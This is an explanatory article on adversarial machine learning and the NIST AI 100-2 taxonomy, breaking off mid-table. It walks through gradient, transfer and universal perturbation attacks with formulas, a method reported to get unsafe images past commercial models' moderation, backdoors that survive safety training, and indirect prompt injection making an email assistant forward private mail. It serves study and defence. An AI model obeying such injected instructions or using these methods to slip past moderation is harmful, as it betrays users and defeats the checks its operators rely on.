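# Functional Adversarial Attacks and the NIST Taxonomy of Adversarial Machine Learning

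## How altered inputs mislead a model, and what "functional attack" means

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data. In many of these attacks, someone changes a system's inputs, or the examples it learns from, until it gives a wrong or harmful output. Some attackers work on one input at a time. Others exploit a regularity across a whole body of data, so that a single pattern, phrase or rule for changing colours can mislead a system on thousands of inputs. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify such attacks and the defences against them for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Their glossary has an entry for "functional attack", a term that other researchers had already used in a different sense.

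### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A common target is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. Developers train it on correctly labeled examples, using an algorithm that adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, until its average error on the examples is small. The examples come from a statistical population called the data distribution, and a good classifier also labels new samples from that population correctly. Any pattern that goes with the label helps a classifier meet this standard, even one too faint for a person to notice. The standard covers only inputs that the population is likely to contain.

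An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a trained model misclassifies it or misbehaves. The alteration is called a perturbation. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), although researchers had defeated spam filters in a similar way by 2004. Szegedy's team took a correctly classified image x and searched for the smallest perturbation r that made the network give x + r a chosen wrong label. The search succeeded for every image and network they tried. With AlexNet, an image classifier, a person could hardly tell the altered images from the originals, but the network labelled them "ostrich".

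Random changes mislead a model far less than changes found by a search. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% right. Changes found by the search, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced accuracy to zero.

Researchers cap the size of a perturbation at a value ε (epsilon), because an attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. They usually measure size in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ norm ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single feature, where a feature is one number in the input, such as the red value of one pixel. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If a perturbation changes one feature by 0.03, another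 by −0.04 and no others, its ℓ∞ size is 0.04 and its ℓ2 size is 0.05. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 8/255 allows each value to change by up to 8.

The size limit is part of the threat model, which specifies the changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows and controls. Most research uses an additive threat model, which lets the attacker change each feature separately by a small, bounded amount.

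### Finding a perturbation with the gradient

Training relies on a cost J(θ, x, y), a number that grows as a model with parameters θ does worse on an input x with correct label y. The training algorithm computes how J responds to a small change in each parameter and moves the parameters so as to lower it. An attacker can turn the same calculation on the input: hold the parameters fixed, compute how J responds to each feature of x (these responses together form the gradient, ∇ₓJ), and move the features so as to raise it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

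δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Every feature moves by the full ε, up where an increase raises the loss and down where a decrease does. An ε of 0.007, one step of the 256-level colour scale, changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, gave to a photograph. With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, a one-layer classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images and a deeper network misclassified 89.4%. Many later attackers use projected gradient descent, which takes a series of smaller steps and pulls the result back inside the limit after each one.

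Goodfellow and colleagues explained that such small steps are powerful because their effects add up across features. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of n features, and the weights have average magnitude m. The sign step then changes the score by ε × m × n. This change grows with the number of features, which is large for images, while the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε. The calculation is exact for a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly around any given input.

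Later evidence supports that second claim less well. Many networks are made of linear pieces, so researchers can check whether an input and its altered version fall on the same piece, as the linear account predicts. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they fall on different pieces, and that a step along the gradient sign meets significantly more non-linearity than a step in a random direction. The gradient step still works on deep networks, but the sum above is at most part of the reason.

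### What the attacker knows

The attacker needs the model's parameters to compute a gradient. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system. Researchers use such attacks mainly to test a defence against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing about the model but may be able to send it inputs and read its answers. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. For example, the attacker may know the model's design but not its parameters, or may have data from the same distribution as the training data.

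Black-box attackers mainly use two methods. They can query the model many times and use its outputs to estimate which input changes will cause errors. They can also compute a perturbation on another model, to which they have full access, and apply it to the target. An attack that succeeds this way is said to transfer.

Szegedy and colleagues had already found in 2013 that adversarial examples can transfer between models. A smaller network misclassified 20.3% of the adversarial examples made for one digit-reading network, whereas larger random noise caused no errors. A relatively large fraction also misled networks trained on a separate set of images. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) used this effect to attack commercial services. They trained a substitute model on the target service's answers, computed adversarial examples on the substitute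 and sent them to the target. After only 800 queries, Amazon's classification service misclassified 96.19% of the examples and Google's 88.94%.

Transfer still works on much larger systems. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked multimodal models, which take images as well as text and reply in words. They altered each image so that three openly available image-and-text models from the CLIP family represented it much like a different, target image. They then showed the altered images to ten commercial models, including GPT 5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. An attack counted as a success when another language model judged the commercial model's description of the altered image close to its description of the target. With the limit ε set to 16/255, the average success rate was 77.1%. On six of the ten models, the rate rose with the limit, from 47.7% at 8/255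 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 81.4% at 16/255.

The same method got unsafe images past moderation. GPT-5.5 recognised 76.3% of the unsafe images before the alteration and 9.1% after it. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5.5 was misled 70% of the time at high effort and 64% of the time with no reasoning.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, add a source of guidance that is easy to obtain. They cover parts of an image, ask an open-source multimodal model to describe what remains, and concentrate the perturbation where covering a part most affects the answers. The attack's best success rate on commercial models was 93% without querying the victim during construction and 97% with queries.

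### An example with 10,000 features

The following calculation shows how an attack can succeed without access to any model, even a substitute. Suppose that inputs have 10,000 features, and that half the inputs belong to class A and half to class B. Each feature has a mean of +0.03 in class A and −0.03 in class B, and the features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.

A single feature is almost useless, since a guess from its sign is right only 51.2% of the time. But the sum of all 10,000 features has a mean of +300 in class A and −300 in class B, with a standard deviation of only 100 because the features' independent variations partly cancel. The sum has the wrong sign only when it is more than three standard deviations from its mean, so a classifier that uses this sign is right 99.87% of the time.

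Now an attacker subtracts 0.06 from every feature of each class A input and adds 0.06 to every feature of each class B input. The sum's mean moves from +300 to −300 in class A and from −300 to +300 in class B, and the classifier's accuracy falls to 0.13%. The perturbation has an ℓ∞ size of 0.06, which is small compared with the ordinary variation of 1. If the attacker instead moved each feature up or down by 0.06 at random, the sum would typically change by about 6, and accuracy would stay at 99.86%.

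The idea comes from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which treats the general case. If each of d faint features has a mean of at least 3/√d, a classifier that combines them can be more than 99% accurate, but shifting each feature by twice its mean pushes accuracy below 1%. The paper's version also has one strong feature that matches the label, say, 95% of the time, and a shift this small cannot reverse it. A classifier that used only this feature would be right 95% of the time with or without an attack. Ordinary training instead produces a classifier that relies on the faint features, because together they predict the label better.

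The attacker in this example uses only the class means, without the model's parameters, gradients or any queries. After the shift, a class A input has exactly the distribution of a class B input, so no classifier that relies on these features can tell the two apart. A classifier that is right 90% of the time on ordinary inputs is right 10% of the time on shifted ones, and a classifier that is more accurate on ordinary inputs does even worse on shifted ones. Full access to the model would not improve the attack, because the gradient step on the summing classifier produces the same shift.

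Tsipras and colleagues suggest that this may hint at why attacks transfer between models. Models trained on separate samples of one population learn to use the same faint features, so a change that reverses those features misleads all of them. In real photographs, however, the features are far from independent, and an attacker has to estimate the regularities from samples. Relying on samples makes this a gray-box attack in NIST's terms, even though the attacker never accesses the model.

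In adversarial training, the best-known defence, the developer attacks the model throughout training and trains it on the altered inputs with their correct labels, so that it learns to rely less on patterns that such changes can reverse.

### Two meanings of "functional attack"

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, began from a weakness of the additive threat model. Its small limit rules out changes that are large and yet hard to notice because they are uniform. A photograph can become a good deal darker all over without looking tampered with. Under their functional threat model the attacker chooses one function f and applies it to every feature of the input:

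- additive: (x₁, …, xₙ) → (x₁ + δ₁, …, xₙ + δₙ)
- functional: (x₁, …, xₙ) → (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Suppose four grey pixels have the values 0.2, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7. An additive change might turn them into 0.23, 0.17, 0.73 and 0.67, so pixels that were equal no longer match. A functional change might turn them into 0.3, 0.3, 0.65 and 0.65. Equal values stay equal, which preserves outlines and shading and lets the attacker make larger changes before anyone notices. Laidlaw and Feizi call an attack that works this way a functional attack.

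The NIST glossary defines a functional attack as one "optimized for a set of data in a domain rather than per data point". This definition covers how the attacker finds the change to the input but does not restrict the form of that change.

The two meanings classify some attacks differently. Laidlaw and Feizi's attack, ReColorAdv, recolours a picture by applying one colour function to all its pixels. Because it fits a new function to each image, it is optimised per data point and falls outside NIST's definition. A universal perturbation, one fixed pattern that misleads a classifier when added to most images, meets that definition, and Vassilev and colleagues call it "a form of functional attack". Under Laidlaw and Feizi's definitions, however, it is additive, because it adds different amounts at different positions and so can make two pixels of the same colour different. The perturbations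 of Nie and colleagues are computed afresh for each image and separately for each pixel, so they are functional in neither sense.

The shift in the 10,000-feature example satisfies both definitions. It applies one function, "subtract 0.06", to every feature of a class A input, and the attacker works it out once for the whole class. Class B needs the opposite sign. Subtracting 0.06 from every input would mislead the classifier on class A but strengthen its correct answers on class B, so its accuracy would be about one half.

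This difference matters when judging a threat. An attack that meets NIST's definition needs only one calculation, which the attacker can do in advance and reuse on future inputs. ReColorAdv needs a new calculation for every picture, with access to a model's gradients.

NIST's report also applies the term "functional" to backdoor triggers, patterns that an attacker plants during training so that the model later gives a chosen output whenever the pattern appears. Vassilev and colleagues count a trigger as functional if it spreads throughout the image or changes according to the input. A trigger that changes with each input is compatible with a definition that excludes attacks optimised per data point if the attacker chooses one rule beforehand and uses it to generate the trigger for every input.

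## How the NIST taxonomy classifies attacks and mitigations

NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, has worked since 2019 on a common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. In the current version, numbered AI 100-2e2025, Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by the system it targets, when it happens, and the attacker's goal, powers and knowledge. They also describe the known defences, which they call mitigations, against each class of attack. They write for people who design, deploy, evaluate and govern AI systems, and the document is not legally binding.

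### From the 2019 draft to the 2025 edition

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published the first draft of *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (NISTIR 8269) on 30 October 2019. NIST later extended the comment deadline from 16 December to 30 January 2020. The centre was still reviewing the comments in December 2020, according to NCCoE's *Artificial Intelligence Adversarial Machine Learning*, and the draft never became a final report. On 8 March 2023, NIST replaced it with a new draft by Alina Oprea and Apostol Vassilev, numbered AI 100-2 (NIST, 2023).

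NIST published the first finished edition, numbered AI 100-2e2023, on 4 January 2024. In its announcement, NIST warned that developers have "no foolproof defense" against such attacks. The current edition followed in March 2025. By then the authors included staff of the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute, two government bodies that test advanced AI models.

*AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025) lists the changes in the 2025 edition. That edition has an index that gives each class of attack an identifier, so that other documents can refer to it exactly. The generative AI section has new or revised material on prompt injection, supply chains, benchmarks, and agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and take actions.

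NIST had published no newer edition by mid-November 2026, although Vassilev had described the report as "maintained annually". The 2025 text has needed only small corrections. In April 2025 NIST uploaded a PDF with corrected author affiliations, and in June it reported an error on the page where the index begins, which it intends to fix in a future revision.

### The five dimensions

The taxonomy first separates attacks on predictive AI from attacks on generative AI, because generative systems face some attacks that predictive ones do not. Predictive AI assigns a label or a number to an input, as a spam filter does. Generative AI produces new content, such as text or images, that resembles its training data.

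The boundary between predictive and generative AI is not always clear, because a generative model can do predictive tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. The attacks by Nie and colleagues on commercial models fall on both sides. When GPT-5.5 had to decide whether an image was unsafe, it was acting as a classifier, so an altered image that misled it fits the definition of evasion. When the models wrote descriptions of an image, they were generating content. The index has no entry for evasion of generative systems, and the closest match is a direct prompting attack, which a user carries out through the system's ordinary inputs.

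The next dimension is the stage of learning at which an attack happens, either training or deployment. All attacks on training count as poisoning, and the attacker may control part of the data, the labels, the model's parameters or the code. After deployment, an attacker can use evasion to change the model's answers or a privacy attack to extract information from it. Backdoor attacks usually span both stages, because the trigger has to appear in training and again in the input.

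Generative AI models are first pre-trained on a huge general dataset, then fine-tuned on a smaller one for a particular purpose. Different companies often carry out the two phases, so a developer who adapts someone else's model can inherit a backdoor. Researchers have built backdoors that survive both fine-tuning and safety training.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four attacker goals. In an availability breakdown, the attacker disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system. In an energy-latency attack, for example, the attacker sends inputs that make a model compute slowly and use much more electricity. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system perform wrongly in a way that suits the attacker. In a privacy compromise, the attacker obtains restricted information, such as personal data or the model's parameters. Misuse enablement applies only to generative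 systems. The attacker gets around the owner's technical restrictions, for instance to obtain instructions for causing harm. Owners restrict different things, but the methods of getting around restrictions are much the same across models, so the taxonomy can cover them without specifying the harm.

The fourth dimension is what the attacker can control. For predictive systems there are six capabilities:

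- Training data control is the power to insert or change some of the training examples.
- Model control is the power to change the model's parameters. In federated learning, where many participants train one model together and send updates to a central server, a dishonest participant has some of this power.
- Testing data control is the power to alter the inputs of a deployed model.
- Label limit means that the attacker cannot choose the labels of the training examples. Someone may be able to submit a file to a malware database, for example, while antivirus software decides how to label it.
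- Source code control is the power to change the training program or a library it relies on.
- Query access is the power to send inputs to the model and see its answers.

Unlike the other five items on the list, label limit restricts the attacker. The taxonomy includes it to distinguish ordinary poisoning from clean-label poisoning, in which the planted examples have correct-looking labels and are harder to spot.

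The taxonomy lists four attacker capabilities for generative systems. Training data control, model control and query access mean roughly what they mean for predictive systems. Resource control is new, and means that the attacker can change documents, web pages or other material that a model will read while it works.

The last dimension is the attacker's knowledge, which the taxonomy classifies as white-box, gray-box or black-box. Vassilev and colleagues include knowledge of any defences on the system in white-box knowledge, so they also class attacks designed to defeat a particular defence as white-box. They consider black-box attacks the most practical because the attacker needs only the interface that every customer uses.

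Real-world reports support that judgement. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the checks it ran for US state agencies. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or presented pictures of somebody else to claim unemployment benefits. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing gradients. The taxonomy covers such attacks, since evasion requires only that someone alters an input and so changes the model's answer, but most of the research it organises concerns far more elaborate methods.

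### Attack classes and identifiers

Every identifier begins with "NISTAML". The next two digits stand for an attacker's goal, and a third digit usually marks a class of attack within it. Evasion is NISTAML.022, where .02 stands for integrity violations and the final 2 for evasion.

| Heading | Predictive systems | Generative systems |
|---|---|---|
| Availability (.01) | Model poisoning .011, clean-label poisoning .012, data poisoning .013, energy-latency .014 | Data poisoning .013, indirect prompt injection .015, prompt injection .018 |
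| Integrity (.02) | Clean-label poisoning .012, clean-label backdoor .021, evasion .022, backdoor poisoning .023, targeted poisoning .024, black-box evasion .025, model poisoning .026 | Data poisoning .013, indirect prompt injection .015, prompt injection .018, backdoor poisoning .023, targeted poisoning .024, misaligned outputs .027 |
| Privacy (.03) | Model extraction .031, reconstruction .032, membership inference .033, property inference .034 | Indirect prompt injection .015, prompt injection .018, backdoor poisoning .023, membership inference .033, prompt extraction .035, leaks from user interactions .036, training data attacks .037, data extraction .038, compromising connected resources .039 |
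| Misuse (.04) | None | Prompt injection .018 |
| Supply chain (.05) | Model poisoning .051 | Model poisoning .051 |

The taxonomy's numbering is not fully systematic. Prompt injection is listed under four attacker goals, always as .018, although .01 is the prefix for availability. Model poisoning has three numbers, .011, .026 and .051, depending on where it appears. Supply chain attacks have their own heading, although a supply chain is a route of attack, not a goal. Black-box evasion is the only class whose number depends on what the attacker knows. The index omits two identifiers used in the body of the report, .016 for availability attacks by indirect prompt injection and .017 for injected instructions that waste time.

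An identifier therefore says little by itself. A full classification also needs the stage, the capabilities and the attacker's knowledge.

"Functional attack" has a glossary entry but no identifier. Vassilev and colleagues use the term under both white-box evasion and backdoor poisoning, because it names a property that attacks in several classes can share. Anyone reporting a functional attack under the NIST scheme has to give the number of its class, such as .022 or .023, and say separately that the attack is functional.

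### Poisoning, privacy attacks and prompt injection

Poisoning attacks differ in how much damage the attacker wants. In availability poisoning, the attacker tries to make the whole model useless. For example, Nelson and colleagues trained a spam filter on spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate emails, so the filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block ordinary mail. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants a wrong answer on a few chosen inputs and normal behaviour on the rest. In backdoor poisoning, the model gives the wrong answer when the input contains a trigger. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model directly, as when a participant in federated learning sends the server a malicious update.

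In some cases, attackers need to poison only about 0.001% of the training data, according to Vassilev. Modern data sets are so large that publishers often distribute them as lists of web addresses. An attacker can buy a listed domain after its registration lapses and replace the content before the next developer downloads it. Real incidents have so far involved systems that kept learning from the public. Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within 24 hours of its release in 2016, and around the same time spammers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's filter in their favour.

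Privacy attacks extract information about the training data or the model. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training set, which is sensitive if the set consists of patients with a rare disease. One of the simplest methods works because training lowers a model's error on its training examples. The attacker measures the error on the record and concludes that the record was in the set if the error is below the average for training examples. Reconstruction attacks recover the content of records, and property inference recovers facts about the data as a whole, such as the share of people in it with a sensitive attribute. In model extraction, the attacker uses queries to learn a model's design or parameters. Extraction can be a step towards another attack, since it turns a black-box attacker into a gray-box or white-box one.

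Prompt injection is possible because language models receive their developers' instructions in the same stream as the material they have to process, so text from an untrusted source can act as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. A jailbreak is a direct attack that gets around restrictions on what the model may produce. In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page or an email that the model will read, and the victim is usually the user. An email assistant might read a message containing an instruction to forward private mail to the sender. Agents increase the danger because they can run code and send data elsewhere.

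### Classifying the stickers on a road sign

Eykholt and colleagues (2018) attacked a classifier that identifies road signs. They computed a pattern to work under varying physical conditions and put it on real signs as black and white stickers. Drivers would still recognise the signs, but the classifier misread them. The five dimensions classify the attack as follows.

1. The classifier chooses a label from a fixed list, so the target is a predictive system.
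2. The model has finished training, and nobody changes it. The attack happens at the deployment stage.
3. The classifier keeps working and reveals nothing confidential, but it gives a wrong label that serves the attacker. The goal is an integrity violation.
4. The attacker never touches the digital image. By changing the sign, however, the attacker changes every photograph that a camera takes of it, which amounts to testing data control. The attack needs no power over the training data, the labels, the parameters or the code.
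5. Vassilev and colleagues place the attack among the white-box evasion attacks, which assume full knowledge of the model.

This is a white-box evasion attack on a predictive system (NISTAML.022). If the attacker could only send photographs to the classifier and see its outputs, it would be black-box evasion (NISTAML.025). If the attacker had earlier added photographs of stickered stop signs, labelled as speed limit signs, to the training data, the same stickers would be a backdoor trigger. The attack would then be backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023), which requires control of both training and testing data.

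The glossary's definition of a functional attack does not specify how varied the "set of data" must be, so it is unclear whether the sticker attack qualifies. It does if each photograph of the sign counts as a separate data point, because the attacker designs one pattern for many possible photographs, taken from different distances and angles. But all the photographs show a single sign, and the stickers have no effect on pictures of other objects, whereas a universal perturbation works on most images of any kind. Vassilev and colleagues do not apply the term to this case.

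### Mitigations and their limits

Mitigations have no identifiers. The NIST report ends its discussion of each class of attack with the defences that researchers have proposed against it.

Most proposed mitigations for evasion attacks have failed. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues later defeated 13 further defences. In each case they adapted their attacks to the defence, which its designers had tested only against weaker attacks. Vassilev and colleagues see promise in adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which have held up better. In randomised smoothing, the defender classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. Formal verification mathematically proves properties of the network's output. However, adversarial training and smoothing usually lower accuracy on ordinary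 inputs, and formal verification has so far been too slow for large networks.

A defender can counter poisoning by cleaning the data or making training less sensitive to bad examples. One early cleaning method, Nelson and colleagues' RONI ("reject on negative impact"), trains the model with and without each example and discards the example if including it lowers accuracy. This suits attacks that degrade the whole model, but a targeted attack barely affects overall accuracy and can pass the test. Defences against backdoors often assume a fixed trigger, which is a weakness against functional triggers. The remedy for attackers buying lapsed domains is simpler. The publisher of a data set can issue a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of each file, so that developers can check that their downloads still match.

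The main defence for privacy is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation can reveal about any one record. Its strength depends on a parameter ε, which is unrelated to the ε used for perturbation size. In the original definition, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. A small ε such as 0.1 allows a change of about 11%. The US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release, which allows a factor of more than 300 million and so guarantees almost nothing by itself. The protection in practice may be much better than this worst case, but it is difficult to calculate. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend that developers also attack their own systems to measure how much information leaks. Differential privacy does not prevent model extraction, because it protects the data rather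 than the model.

To defend against prompt injection, developers can train models to give some instructions priority over others, mark untrusted text, or use a second model to detect attacks, but none of these offered full protection when the 2025 edition appeared. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume the model will at some point obey an attacker, and limit the damage. For instance, a designer might give one model access to private data and have a separate model, without that access, read web pages.

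One limit on all the mitigations is that improving one desirable property can worsen another. Suppose a company has three versions of an image classifier. Version A is right on 95% of ordinary images and 30% of attacked ones, version B on 85% and 55%, and version C on 83% and 50%. The company can discard C, because B is better on both counts. Neither A nor B is better on both, so the company has to decide how much accuracy it will give up for protection. A and B form a Pareto front, the set of versions that no other version beats on every count. Vassilev and colleagues recommend comparing defences in this way, and they warn of similar conflicts between robustness and fairness and between privacy and fairness.

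Defences against evasion and poisoning are also hard to compare because the field lacks reliable benchmarks and papers often make very different assumptions. Generative AI has better public benchmarks, such as HarmBench for jailbreaks and AgentDojo for prompt injection against agents. Even a good benchmark measures only known attacks, so researchers who propose a defence should also try to break it. Few do so thoroughly, because the work is slow and a successful attack would count against their own proposal.

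The most fundamental limit on mitigations is the lack of security proofs. Much of modern cryptography rests on proofs that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions. No comparable general proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and some theoretical results show that certain defences can never be complete. Developers adopt most mitigations because they seem to work, and a new attack can defeat them. Vassilev sees this as the reason for the field's rapid growth, which produced more than 11,354 papers between 2021 and July 2024.

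### Criticism of the taxonomy

The most detailed criticism concerns the 2019 draft. In January 2020, April Galyardt, Jonathan Spring and Nathan VanHoudnos of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) sent NIST their objections, which they published as *Comments on NIST IR 8269*. Their main complaint was that the draft followed the interests of academic researchers, who study algorithms, and neglected the people who protect working systems.

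They argued that a system can be secure only relative to a security policy, which states what its owner needs to protect. Their example is a camera with a model that counts people and can save a small picture of each one. At a door with a badge reader, the owner wants every person counted and the pictures saved for later audits, so an intruder who avoids the count has breached security. In a pharmacy that counts customers to plan its staffing, anybody may enter and the policy is to protect customers' identities, so turning on picture saving would be a breach.

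Suppose the model fails to detect people in winter hats. At the door, this is a security risk. In the pharmacy, it only makes the figures less accurate, even if someone designs a hat specially to defeat the model. The NIST taxonomy would class the specially designed hat as evasion, an integrity violation, in both places. The 2025 edition would still class both cases the same way, but it does limit what the classification is for. Vassilev and colleagues make no recommendations about how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on the application, and they deliberately leave aside how organisations should decide whether to use an AI system. The system's owner therefore has to work out whether an attack matters.

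The SEI reviewers also found attacks that did not fit into the draft. Many organisations keep a set of benchmark data to check that a deployed model still works. An attacker who tampers with this set can make a good model appear to be failing, so that the owner pays for needless retraining, or can hide that a model has become unreliable. The draft had a label for the first attack but none for the second. The 2025 index still has no class for attacks on monitoring data. Vassilev and colleagues also leave attacks on the platforms around a model to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies, so they have only partly met the reviewers' request for a view of the whole system.

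NIST has changed its definitions much more. The draft defined most terms as if every system were a classifier. It required a poisoning attack to increase the number of misclassified samples, which left out attacks on systems that group data without labels. The 2025 glossary defines poisoning as any attack that interferes with a model during training. The draft defined an adversarial example by a small, "worst-case" perturbation, and the reviewers asked how anyone would measure "worst". The newer definition sets no condition on size and includes any misbehaviour as well as misclassification. Ensemble learning, which the draft treated as a method for classifiers, now covers any combination of several models' predictions. The current edition also includes attackers' goals as a dimension, which the reviewers had listed among the missing terms. NIST thanks its commenters only in general terms,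 so it is not possible to tell which of these changes came from SEI.

The use of the term "privacy" remains in dispute. The reviewers objected that the draft treated privacy as a kind of confidentiality, when it is also a human right with a legal meaning. The 2025 edition uses privacy as the main heading and includes the theft of a company's model parameters under it, although such theft harms nobody's privacy in the everyday sense. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that traditional cybersecurity would call this confidentiality and say they follow the usage of adversarial machine learning researchers.

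Clive Robinson raised a broader doubt in a comment on the Schneier on Security blog post *A Taxonomy of Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Mitigations* (2025). He wrote that people who compile taxonomies often impose an arbitrary order on their material. The numbering of model poisoning and prompt injection gives the remark some support. But arbitrary numbers can still be useful if everybody uses the same ones, and this is the main argument for the NIST scheme. The scheme's weakness is that classes can change between editions, and the report has no rule for keeping identifiers stable.

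### MITRE ATLAS and other NIST documents

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that does research for the government, maintains ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), a knowledge base of attacks on particular products. The NIST report takes several cases from it, including the evasion of a Palo Alto Networks detector for malware traffic, a universal attack on Cylance's malware detector, and an attack on Proofpoint's email protection that used a substitute model. Researchers carried out these three attacks as demonstrations, and no criminal use followed. ATLAS also records a poisoning incident at VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files, where someone submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family and caused the service to misclassify it. A security team can look in ATLAS for what has happened to products like its own, and in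 the NIST report for the general class of an attack and the defences that researchers have tried against it.

NIST intends the taxonomy as a vocabulary for its other publications. The report takes its concepts of security, resilience and robustness from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The taxonomy excludes flaws that need no attacker, such as ordinary programming mistakes, and Vassilev refers developers to a separate NIST document on secure software development for generative AI. He also expects companies to build the identifiers into products that check compliance.

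More recently, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues have begun to adapt the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's main guide for organisations that manage security risks, to AI. Their *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, IR 8596, is an initial preliminary draft. It deals with what an organisation should do about its risks, which the taxonomy does not cover.

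## One perturbation that misleads a classifier on most images

In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues computed a universal perturbation, a single faint pattern, for each of six image classifiers. The patterns changed the classifiers' labels on 78% to 94% of photographs that had not been used to compute them.

### Two conditions and a procedure for meeting them

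Write k(x) for the label that a classifier gives to an image x. A universal perturbation v has to meet two conditions:

- ‖v‖ ≤ ε
- k(x + v) ≠ k(x) for at least a share T of the images in the data distribution

Here ε is the usual size limit, and T is a target for the fooling rate, the share of images whose label changes when someone adds v. An attacker cannot try v on the whole distribution, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues worked with a sample:

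1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next image x in the sample. If the classifier already gives x + v a different label from x, move on.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change that pushes x + v over to another label, and add it to v.
4. If v now exceeds the limit, replace it with the nearest perturbation that does not.
5. Go through the sample again and again until v changes the label of the target share of images.

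Suppose the limit is 10 on the 0–255 colour scale, and v has reached +8 at one pixel value and −3 at another. Misleading the classifier on the next image requires adding +5 and −2. The sums are +13 and −5, and step 4 cuts the first to +10. After the cut, v may no longer mislead the classifier on this image or on an earlier one. The procedure therefore needs several passes and is not guaranteed to reach its target.

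### DeepFool, the method inside step 3

To find the smallest extra change, the team used the algorithm from *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015). It looks for the shortest path to the decision boundary, the surface in the space of possible inputs where a classifier switches from one label to another.

For a linear classifier with two labels, simple geometry gives the answer. The classifier computes a score f(x) = w·x + b and chooses a label by the score's sign, so the boundary is the flat surface where the score is zero. The shortest way to a flat surface is perpendicular to it:

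r = −(f(x) / ‖w‖²) w

With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), the score is 20 and ‖w‖² is 25, so the perturbation is r = −(20/25)w = (−2.4, −3.2). It has an ℓ2 norm of 4 and moves the input to (0.6, 0.8), where the score is zero.

A deep network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool approximates the network as linear around the current point, takes the step that would reach the boundary under that approximation, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. With many labels, it computes the distance to the boundary with each rival label and steps toward the nearest. At the end it lengthens the total change by 2% so that the image lands just past the boundary. The method is greedy and does not always find the smallest possible change.

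In practice DeepFool comes close to finding the smallest perturbation. On GoogLeNet its average perturbation had 0.19% of the image's ℓ2 norm, whereas the fast gradient sign method needed 4.7% to mislead the network on 90% of images. This comparison favours DeepFool because the sign method moves every feature by the same amount, which is efficient under an ℓ∞ limit but not under an ℓ2 limit. The original search by Szegedy's team also minimises ℓ2 size, and DeepFool's main advantage over it was speed. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image instead of more than 50 and found perturbations of nearly the same size.

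### Fooling rates, sample size and transfer

The six networks sorted photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built each perturbation from 10,000 training images and tested it on the 50,000 validation images. They set the limit at 10 for ℓ∞ perturbations and 2,000 for ℓ2 perturbations, in each case about 4% of an average image's norm. The last two columns show the results of applying one network's ℓ∞ perturbation to the others.

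| Network attacked | Own perturbation, ℓ∞ | Own perturbation, ℓ2 | Perturbation from VGG-19 | Perturbation from GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% | 57.2% | 43.8% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% | 64.0% | 46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% | 73.5% | 39.2% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 39.8% |
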